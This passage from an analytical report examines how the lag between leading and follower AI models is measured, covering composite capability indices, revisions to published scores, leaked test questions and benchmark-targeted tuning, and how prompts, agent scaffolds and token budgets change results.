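To fit the scale, CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the table of results. In May it gave equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also gave equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. If every problem had counted equally instead, SWE-bench Verified, with 489 problems, would have counted for more than eight times as much as SMT, with 58. But equal weights can give a single test a lot of influence. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning in CAISI's results table, so it may have carried a fifth of the total weight.

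### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI score. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. The formula predicts average scores on whole benchmarks because, as Ho and colleagues explain, results for individual questions are often unavailable. The slope makes up for some of the missing detail. It is shallow when a benchmark has both very easy and very hard questions, because scores then rise gradually as models become more capable.

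Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier would take two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and 11 months on ARC-AGI. The slope also determines how much an error in a benchmark score changes the estimate of a model's ability. Near the middle of the range, a model that scored five percentage points too high by luck would look 2.5 ECI points better based on WeirdML alone, but only one point better based on ARC-AGI alone. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI therefore gives more precise information about models near the middle of its range,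 and these models' scores on it have more influence on the index.

The formula alone does not fix the scale. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI settles this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In the original paper, these models had raw capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, and o3 had 2.51. Converted to the published scale, o3 scores:

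130 + 20 × (2.51 − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81) = 146.7

Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes the mean of that range as the model's score. The new method also accounts for some benchmarks being noisier than others.

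### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of test results. The company chooses the weights, and the index doesn't estimate difficulty. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine evaluations in four categories worth 25% each: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The weights of single evaluations range from 5% to 15%. For example, a test of long office projects counts three times as much as a test of questions about long documents.

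Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives category scores for Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. It scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. The average of about 26 matches its official total. If coding and science counted for 40% each and the other two categories for 10% each, the total would be 20.

Such a change might not affect the lag. If the leader's models had the same mix of strengths and weaknesses, their totals would fall too, and Mistral Large 4 would still match the same leader model. The choice of weights matters when the leader and the follower are good at different things.

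A weighted average is easy to check, but it needs a result from every model on every test. When the tests change, someone has to run the old models again or leave them out. On 2 November 2026, only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a total on version 5.0. Missing totals are a serious problem for time-to-match, which depends on knowing when the leader's older models reached each score. Artificial Analysis instead uses IRT for the Progress Index, the scale behind Raschka's lags.

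### Whether one number is enough

All these composites assume that a single number can describe how capable a model is. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. They used one number because few people had tried to put different benchmarks on one scale, and they wanted to see whether the simplest version worked.

There is good evidence that putting many benchmarks on one scale works fairly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was almost as high between tests of different subjects (0.68) as between tests of the same subject (0.79). Ho and colleagues found that their combined capability scores explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, more than most single benchmarks did (the median of 18 was 62%). That check would be less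 convincing today, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons among the ECI's inputs.

These correlations probably overstate how well one number separates models of similar strength. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, so scores on any two tests will correlate. But time-to-match usually depends on close comparisons between strong models, where differences between skills matter more.

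Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such differences. A single factor accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Models scored high on a second, much weaker factor if they were good at working as agents but worse at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, hence the title. The article offers two explanations for the dominant factor. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated skills at once because customers want them all. If the second explanation is right, a follower with less money could keep up in a few skills and fall behind in the rest, and this would not be visible in a single number.

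Other researchers disagree about how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study from 2023 found a single general factor, while another from the same year found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the ECI's single number with four, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent and older question-answering tests. This version predicted scores left out of the fit much better. Some of the improvement may come from the human groups in the data. Most people score very high on the puzzles and close to chance on the hardest science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale could rank both correctly.

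The four-number version was hard to estimate reliably, which helps explain why analysts keep using a single number. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Without extra assumptions, such as that each new model in a family is probably better than the last, repeated runs gave different answers.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a useful test of the assumption because it was close to the frontier on one coding benchmark but far behind on ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning. It scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, against 81% for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.5 times as high. On ARC-AGI-2 the scores were 46% and 79%, and GPT-5.5's odds were 4.4 times as high. But the ratio was also about 4.5 on PortBench, another coding benchmark, so it varied as much between two coding benchmarks as between coding and abstract reasoning.

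An invented follower makes the effect on the lag clearer. Suppose the leader gains one point a month in both coding and abstract reasoning, and the follower is two points behind in coding and 12 points behind in reasoning. On a composite that gives coding a weight of w, the lag in months is:

lag = 2w + 12(1 − w)

With equal weights, the lag is seven months. It falls to four months if coding gets 80% of the weight and rises to ten if coding gets 20%. More testing wouldn't show which figure is right, because all three correctly describe the same follower. The seven-month average would mislead anyone who needs to know the lag in one skill, because the follower isn't seven months behind in either.

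Analysts can avoid this by fitting a separate scale for each subject. CAISI does so for hacking, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* covers mathematics, software engineering and hacking. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks for that subject. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The method can show which developer first reached a given level in mathematics, but not whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in software engineering, because it forces scores in every subject to rise at the same overall pace.

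### When old scores change

A model's score on a fitted scale can change without anyone testing the model again, because every estimate depends on the others, whereas its recorded score on a single benchmark normally stays the same. For example, a new result for one model changes the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which changes the scores of other models tested on it. The ECI has also grown from 38 benchmarks in the original paper to 59.

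Corrections to a benchmark have the same effect. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers, so Epoch AI now rescales the results to make the highest attainable score count as 100%. With 57% as the maximum, a raw score of 40% becomes 70%.

Epoch AI's tables from May and September 2026 show how far scores can move in about three months:

| Model | May | September | Change |
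|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.13 | 133.12 | −0.01 |
| o1 | 142.83 | 142.67 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.19 | 155.07 | +0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | 161.71 | +2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 | 154.61 | −2.02 |
| Muse Spark | 155.11 | 152.56 | −2.55 |

The scores of DeepSeek-V3 and o1 barely changed. Both are older models, and their scores lie between the two anchors at 130 and 150, which fix that part of the scale. The other four models score above the upper anchor and were still new in May, so there had been less time to test them. They also matter most for measuring the current lag. At 14 points a year, the changes for GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark each equal about two months of progress.

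The revisions changed some past lags much more than that. For example, Google's lag behind GPT-5.2 Pro was 70 days on the May scores but 245 days on the September scores. In September, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was half a point too low to match GPT-5.2 Pro, so the first Google model to match it was Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 13 August. Counting scores within one point as a match would have kept the lag at 70 days.

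Meta's Muse Spark, a closed model released on 8 April, shows the same problem. In the May data, the earliest model it had not matched was GPT-5.3 Codex, so it was two months behind at release. In the September data, it had not matched the older Gemini 3 Pro either, so it was 4.6 months behind at release.

Weighted averages change when the company behind them revises the tests. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, the best models scored 50 or less on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. In June 2026, the company upgraded three evaluations, removed one and changed the weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026). An August update, which the company described as minor, raised scores slightly by improving the grading (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Even a small rise like this can make a lag look shorter than it is if an analyst compares a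 follower's new score with a leader's old one.

CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 between May and July, which seems to have removed the domain of abstract reasoning from its overall scale. None of the 15 benchmarks described in the July report tests abstract reasoning. The change would tend to help a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did badly on ARC-AGI-2.

Anyone who publishes a series of lags should recalculate the whole series from one version of the scores and give that version's date. Keeping the old tables available lets readers see whether a lag changed because of a new model or because of revised estimates of existing scores.

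### Weights, coverage and public tests

Critics can fairly call the weights arbitrary. Artificial Analysis has no formula to justify counting coding for 25%, and CAISI's equal weights are also a choice. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which prevented it from picking tests that favoured one side, but the set can still give too much weight to some skills.

The ECI has no hand-set weights, but the choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions. They say users can apply the method to benchmarks they trust, or give those benchmarks more weight. The best check is to recalculate the lag with several reasonable sets of weights and see how much it changes.

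Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the size of an ECI point depends on the model's assumptions, as with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. As with log-odds, spacing the points differently would change tolerances, trend lines and any conversion from points to months, but not a strict lag between actual releases.

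Missing scores are a bigger problem. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is 19% of the possible combinations and about seven scores per model. If a model's few results come from tests that suit it, its composite score will be too high. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so that a model can't qualify on tests that are far too easy or too hard for it. This rule makes the estimates more reliable but delays them. DeepSeek V4 Pro still had no score in the May table, about five weeks after its release.

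The ECI also relies heavily on public tests, and some of its scores come from developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI replies that it runs many tests itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. This reduces the problem of selective reporting, but the ECI can still overestimate models trained to do well on particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

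## Leaked test questions and training aimed at the benchmark

Combining many benchmarks does not correct for inflated scores if most of the benchmarks are affected. Developers train language models on text and code from much of the internet, which includes published test questions and often their answers. They can also train models specifically for the benchmarks that customers and journalists look at. Both can raise a model's scores by more than its ability justifies. If this inflates the follower's scores more than the leader's, the measured lag is too short.

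### Four ways to score too high

The simplest case is verbatim leakage, where the training data contain the exact test questions or answers. This can happen by accident. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs that programmers had already fixed in public Python projects, so a developer that trains on recent copies of those projects often trains on the fixes too. Developers commonly try to prevent leakage by deleting training text that shares long runs of words with a test.

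That filter misses test questions that have been paraphrased or translated, such as a forum post that restates a question or a Chinese version of an English problem. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) report in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that some developers therefore also remove text that is close in meaning to test questions. Nobody can be sure that such a filter catches every variant.

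A developer can also train a model on new tasks built to resemble the test. This benchmark-targeted tuning doesn't use leaked questions, so searching the training data for them finds nothing. The model does improve, but more narrowly than its score suggests. Practice on thousands of bugs in public Python projects would probably help a model more on SWE-bench Verified than on a company's own code. There is no clear line between this and ordinary training, since anyone who wants a good programming model would train it to fix bugs.

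Finally, a developer can report only favourable results, by publishing the best of several versions or leaving out benchmarks where its model did badly. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) point out in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that developers now present their models' abilities mainly in press releases and blog posts, where they choose which benchmarks to highlight.

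### Why followers tend to gain more

The leader often takes a test while it is new. By the time the follower trains the model that matches the leader's score, people have discussed the questions, posted solutions and made the test a standard target. The age of the questions can greatly affect a model's score. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones.

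Time-to-match is especially exposed to this because it compares a new model from the follower with an older one from the leader. Suppose that leaks and tuning add c points to every new model's score for each month since the test came out, on both sides alike. Real progress adds r points a month, and the follower is truly τ months behind. On any date the follower trails by rτ points, but the leader's scores rise by r + c points a month, so:

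measured lag = τ × r / (r + c)

If real progress adds two points a month and leaks and tuning add another half point a month, a true lag of eight months is measured as 6.4 months. This happens even though new models on both sides gain equally from leaks on any given date. If the follower also filters its data less carefully or tunes harder for the test, the measured lag shrinks further.

The bias instead makes the lag look too long if the leader had better access to the questions, perhaps because it paid for the test or because its servers received the questions during earlier testing. The same happens if older models owed more of their scores to leaked answers than newer models do. In both cases the leader's early scores are inflated, so the follower takes longer to match them.

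### The lag on public and private benchmarks

The best-known estimate of the overall effect comes from *How far behind are open models?*, published in May 2026. The researchers divided their roughly 110 data points between nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. The public group includes GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The private group includes FrontierMath, WeirdML, METR's time horizons and SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions. For each group, they drew a smoothed curve through the lags and estimated a 90% band around it by resampling.

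Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and have grown since. The two groups have no benchmark in common, so the researchers took the shared pattern as a sign, though not proof, that the trend is real. Counting only Chinese open models made almost no difference from July 2024 onwards.

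The researchers concluded that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. They suggested that open developers fail to remove some test questions from their training data, train towards the tests, or both. Epoch AI's estimate of four to six months for early 2026 is consistent with the lag measured on public benchmarks, which is expected because its index relies heavily on public tests.

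A four-month difference would require a lot of inflation. On a test where the leader gains two points a month, the follower's public scores would have to be inflated by about eight points more than the leader's. If timing alone were responsible, as in the formula above, leaks and tuning would have to add 1.6 points for every two points of real progress.

### Other explanations for the difference

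The two groups of benchmarks also test different things. The public group includes GSM8K and MMLU, on which strong models have long scored near the maximum. The private group includes FrontierMath's very hard problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Open models might be further behind on the private benchmarks even if no questions had leaked. When the researchers grouped the benchmarks by skill, the lag was longest for reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the data can't separate the effect of the skill from the effect of secrecy.

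CAISI's July 2026 results allow a closer comparison, because CAISI gave the same models a public and a private test of programming. The table shows how many times higher each American model's odds of success were than those of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, calculated from CAISI's scores:

| American model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
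| Mythos Preview | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the private one, but Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by the same amount on both. The Opus 4.8 result weakens what would otherwise look like strong evidence that GLM-5.2's public score is inflated. Either Opus 4.8's public score is inflated about as much, or GPT-5.5 is unusually good at translating programs between languages, which is what PortBench tests. The private scores are also imprecise. Going by CAISI's standard errors, the true ratio for Opus 4.8 on PortBench could be from about 1.3 to 3.5.

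Faulty hosting could also make open models look worse on private tests. To keep their questions secret, the testers behind WeirdML, FrontierMath and METR's time horizons run open models through outside companies that promise not to store the data. Such a company may run a model slightly wrong without anyone noticing. Faulty hosting can't explain GLM-5.2's PortBench score, since CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced the developer's published result on GPQA Diamond.

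Questions from some private benchmarks may have been exposed to closed developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation does not publish the ARC-AGI questions it uses for scoring, but it has to send them to closed developers' servers to test their models. If this helped closed models, they crossed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lag measured on private benchmarks is too long. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI each have two versions in the study, so this affects four of the eight private benchmarks.

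Selective reporting may also have shortened the lag on public benchmarks, since developers or outside contributors supplied most of the scores for GSM8K, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The researchers found only six benchmarks where one independent tester had run every model in the same way and about which they had no other reservation: the public GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and the private WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons. Comparing the lags on just these six would be a fairer test, though the public and private benchmarks would still test different skills.

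Private tests may also cover fewer open models than public tests do, because only a test's owner can run it, and the missing models would lengthen the measured lag. A reader of the study pointed out that the last Chinese model METR had tested was from November 2025.

Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects AI presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones, because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. But he calls it naive to attribute their high scores to overfitting alone. That fits the evidence so far. The lag measured on public benchmarks is probably too short and the lag measured on private ones may be too long, so the true lag could easily be somewhere in between.

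### A new version of GSM8K

A cleaner experiment changes only whether the models could have seen the questions. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and compared each model's scores on the two sets.

The comparison works only if the new problems are equally hard. The researchers asked for the same mix of problems by number of steps and discarded some so that the answers were of similar size. They then made three checks:

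- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one and paid them to find the odd one out. People were right 22% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- They gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. The average was 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from the new set, so the new problems may have been slightly easier.
- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed, and found little difference between the sets.

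The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k, and followers' scores fell more than leaders'. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, and Google's open Gemma models showed the same pattern more weakly. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

Leaders may have filtered their data better, but Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that the leaders' models were strong enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. Mistral Large, Mistral's strongest model, was the only one in its family without a drop, and it seemed improbable that the company had cleaned the data for just that model. Time-to-match depends on the follower's best models, so leaked questions would have distorted the lag less than the 8% suggests.

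The researchers also found that scores tended to drop more on the new set for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's exact text. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, so memorised questions seem to explain only part of the drop. Tuning on similar problems may explain some of the rest.

### Who remembers SWE-bench Verified

More recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, which was not among the 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an attempt to make three models recite the benchmark's tasks. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description and the official fix, and let it question each model for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

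All three are closed models, so the audit shows that leaders had been trained on the answers, but not whether followers had been trained on more of them. The effect on a leader's score could be large. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, for example because the hidden tests required a detail that the description left out. In one case, the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the detail from the project's history. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. The best score on the benchmark had risen by six points in the previous six months, so if GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, memorization raised its score by about as much as six months of progress.

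Wu, He and colleagues (*BenchChecker*, 2026) compared many more models, including open ones. To test whether a model had trained on a project, they gave it the beginnings of code snippets that recur in that project but are rare elsewhere, and counted how often it completed them exactly. They then checked whether the official bug fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. If both tests were positive, they flagged the task as one the model had probably seen. The method worked well on three models with known training data.

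Wu and colleagues flagged between 65% and 74% of the tasks for the models below, and recalculated each model's best published result without them:

| Model | Release | All tasks | Unflagged tasks | Relative drop | Drop adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29% | 24% |
| o1 (closed) | September 2024 | 64.6% | 55.0% | 15% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | December 2024 | 42.0% | 26.4% | 37% | 32% |
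| Qwen3-Coder (open) | July 2025 | 69.6% | 62.6% | 10% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10% | 6% |

The last column compares each model's score on the unflagged tasks with the score expected from its success rates on all tasks of the same length. This comparison is needed because the unflagged tasks include a larger share of long, difficult ones, which would lower the scores even without any leaks. The adjustment is incomplete because a fix that programmers later rewrote goes unflagged, and such bugs may be harder for reasons other than length.

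In late 2024, the follower, DeepSeek-V3, lost 37% of its score, compared with 15% for the leader, o1, and 29% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a better comparison for time-to-match because its score was close to DeepSeek-V3's, whereas o1 was much stronger, and stronger models generally lose less. By mid-2025, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 had equal drops. Doubao-Seed, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had the smallest drop of all, 5%.

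Removing the flagged tasks does not change the strict lags in these data. DeepSeek-V3 is still seven months behind GPT-4o, the first closed model to score at least as high, and Qwen3-Coder is still two months behind Claude 4. With so few models, only a large change in scores could have altered either figure.

In one case the bias was the opposite, and the public score made the follower look slightly worse than it was. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, lost 14%, more than Qwen3-Coder, which came out three months later. Qwen3-Coder was 1.4 points ahead of o3 on all tasks and 3.7 points ahead on the unflagged ones. Wu and colleagues found that the effect of leaks has generally fallen over time, from 42% for GPT-4, which would tend to make measured lags behind older leaders too long.

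Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects instead of removing tasks. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, and reordered or rewrote parts of the code, while keeping the programs' behaviour the same. A model that relied on its memory of the original code should do worse on the disguised version. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 72.8% to 66.8%, GPT-5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 46.8% to 35.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the follower, lost least, but it took more than twice as many steps as before, and this extra work may have made up for some of its lost familiarity with the code.

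To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini 110 tasks from after its release. It solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. That supports their explanation, but the standard error of each score is about 3.6 points, so the check could have missed a drop of several points. They did not repeat it with DeepSeek's model.

Together, these results give little reason to think that leaks on SWE-bench Verified still favour followers. We can infer less from them about tuning aimed at the benchmark, because a model that has practised on thousands of similar bugs could also do well on unflagged tasks.

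### Choosing the best version on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons and found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before the release of Llama 4, and Google tested ten in early 2025.

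To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was due to chance, but a developer allowed to withhold the lower score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Developers also receive the questions that Arena users ask their models. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together got about 30%. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a test closely related to the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The leading developers had more of this data to tune their models to the benchmark.

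The advantage also went to an open-weight model, Llama 4, which had the most private versions. The researchers disclosed that most of them worked at Cohere, whose own open-weight models compete on the Arena. On balance, the Arena's rules probably made the lag between open and closed models look too long and Meta's own lag look too short.

### Defences against inflated scores

A new set of matched questions like GSM1k gives the clearest evidence, but it takes a lot of work to write. Scale AI's annotators wrote 2,108 problems to end up with 1,205. A new set is also useful only for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k secret but promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

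Testers can also use questions written after the models' training ended, so that no model has seen the answers. To measure time-to-match, they need to test both the leader's old models and the follower's latest model on the new questions. Because both sides take the same test, it doesn't have to be as hard as any earlier one. But developers retire old closed models, and once nobody can run the leader's earlier models, only their scores on the old questions are available.

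Another approach is to leave out tasks that a model seems to have memorised. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7's headline scores on three versions of SWE-bench. Leaving out tasks makes each score more credible but harder to compare, unless every developer leaves out the same ones. Wu and colleagues flagged different tasks for different models, so their results have this problem too.

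Fixing the set of benchmarks in advance, as CAISI did, prevents selective reporting but does not address leaked questions. If the list is published too early, developers can tune their models for those benchmarks.

### What private tests cost

Keeping questions secret prevents most leakage, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because anyone can read its tasks. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. The first version of FrontierMath had even more errors, and outsiders could not have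 checked the full set.

Truong and colleagues add that the owner of a private test may have a conflict of interest, for example if it also sells data or advice to the developers it ranks. They propose keeping the questions and answers secret while publishing what the test measures, how it is scored and the evidence that it is valid. They compare this to the SAT, the American university admission test. Its owner keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

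Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has a limit. A student remembers a few exam questions, but testing a closed model sends every question to its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues believed that developers do not usually train on such data, but still withheld some problems in case they were wrong. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Any leak from repeated testing is therefore more likely to reach developers of closed models first, and a private test may overstate their lead more the longer it stays in use.

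## How test conditions change the score

Even on questions no model has seen, a score depends partly on how testers ran the model. They choose the prompt, the software the model acts through, how much it may write and how many attempts it gets. For an open-weight model, they also choose whose computers run it. If these conditions suited one of the two models being compared better than the other, the measured lag is misleading.

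### Prompts

Scores on CAISI's mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without Z.ai's prompt, which only asks for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence score. For a model that gets 98% on SMT, a drop of that size means at least three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same mathematics scores, to the nearest point, in CAISI's May and July tables, so CAISI probably did not rerun them with the new prompt.

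A prompt chosen for one model favours that model, in this case the follower. But leaving the prompt out can also be unfair, because closed models often come with their developer's instructions already in place. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people compare chatbots' answers. The site at first ran open models without such instructions, and the paper acknowledges that this may have put those models at a disadvantage.

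Test conditions often have little effect on scores in simple tests. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and randomness settings. The test has only 198 questions, and scores varied about as much when the researchers repeated it with the same settings. Prompts can matter more in long tasks that require tools.

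### Agent software

In programming and hacking tests, a model works through a scaffold, or harness, which is a program that runs its commands, returns the results and decides when to stop. According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Scaffolds matter most for weaker models, so a poor scaffold tends to make the follower look worse.

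Later experiments found smaller effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared models on AI research tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and in their own developers' software. Using the developer's software raised the average score by 0.055 for Kimi-K2.7-Code, a Chinese model, and by 0.019 for GPT-5.5. Testing all the models in Claude Code therefore lowered Kimi's score slightly more than GPT-5.5's, but the ranking stayed the same.

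In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), two harnesses running the same model scored within five points of each other in eight of 12 comparisons. Changing the harness altered the result on about as many tasks as rerunning the test did. The paper also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Some of the large differences in other studies may therefore come from poor connections rather than better software.

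The scaffold also affects how many tokens (word fragments) a model reads and writes. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds. A token limit that Kimi K3 stays well under in one scaffold could stop it before it finishes a task in another.

### Token budgets

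A 2026 study of AI hacking ability by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, shows how much a token limit can affect the score. The study measured time horizons, and ten security professionals calibrated its estimates of how long the tasks take people (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). With two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With ten million, the figure rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

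Horizons in the study have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Dividing the gain by this rate of progress converts it into months:

log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 1.76 × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

GLM-5, the newest open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. Giving one closed model five times as many tokens had an effect nearly twice as large as that lag. If every model gained equally from extra tokens, giving the closed models ten million tokens and GLM-5 two million would have produced a lag of almost 16 months. Under the same assumption, GLM-5 would have appeared to be ahead if the budgets had been reversed.

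Raising the token limit for both sides changes the lag only if one side makes better use of the extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer frontier models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the limit doubled, and the models solved about 8% of tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. If open models benefit less from long runs than the newest closed models, a low limit hides part of the leader's advantage and makes the measured lag too short.

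AISI nevertheless sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens on its short hacking tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit keeps results comparable over time. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their time horizons. When AISI compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it also ran a larger set of tasks with 50 million tokens each. The open models still matched the same closed models, which is good evidence that the low limit did not distort the lag on those tasks.

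The token limit could matter more in AISI's simulated networks, where a model must complete a long series of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 100 million. In one 32-step network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so a test with a much lower limit would have shown the two models as equal.

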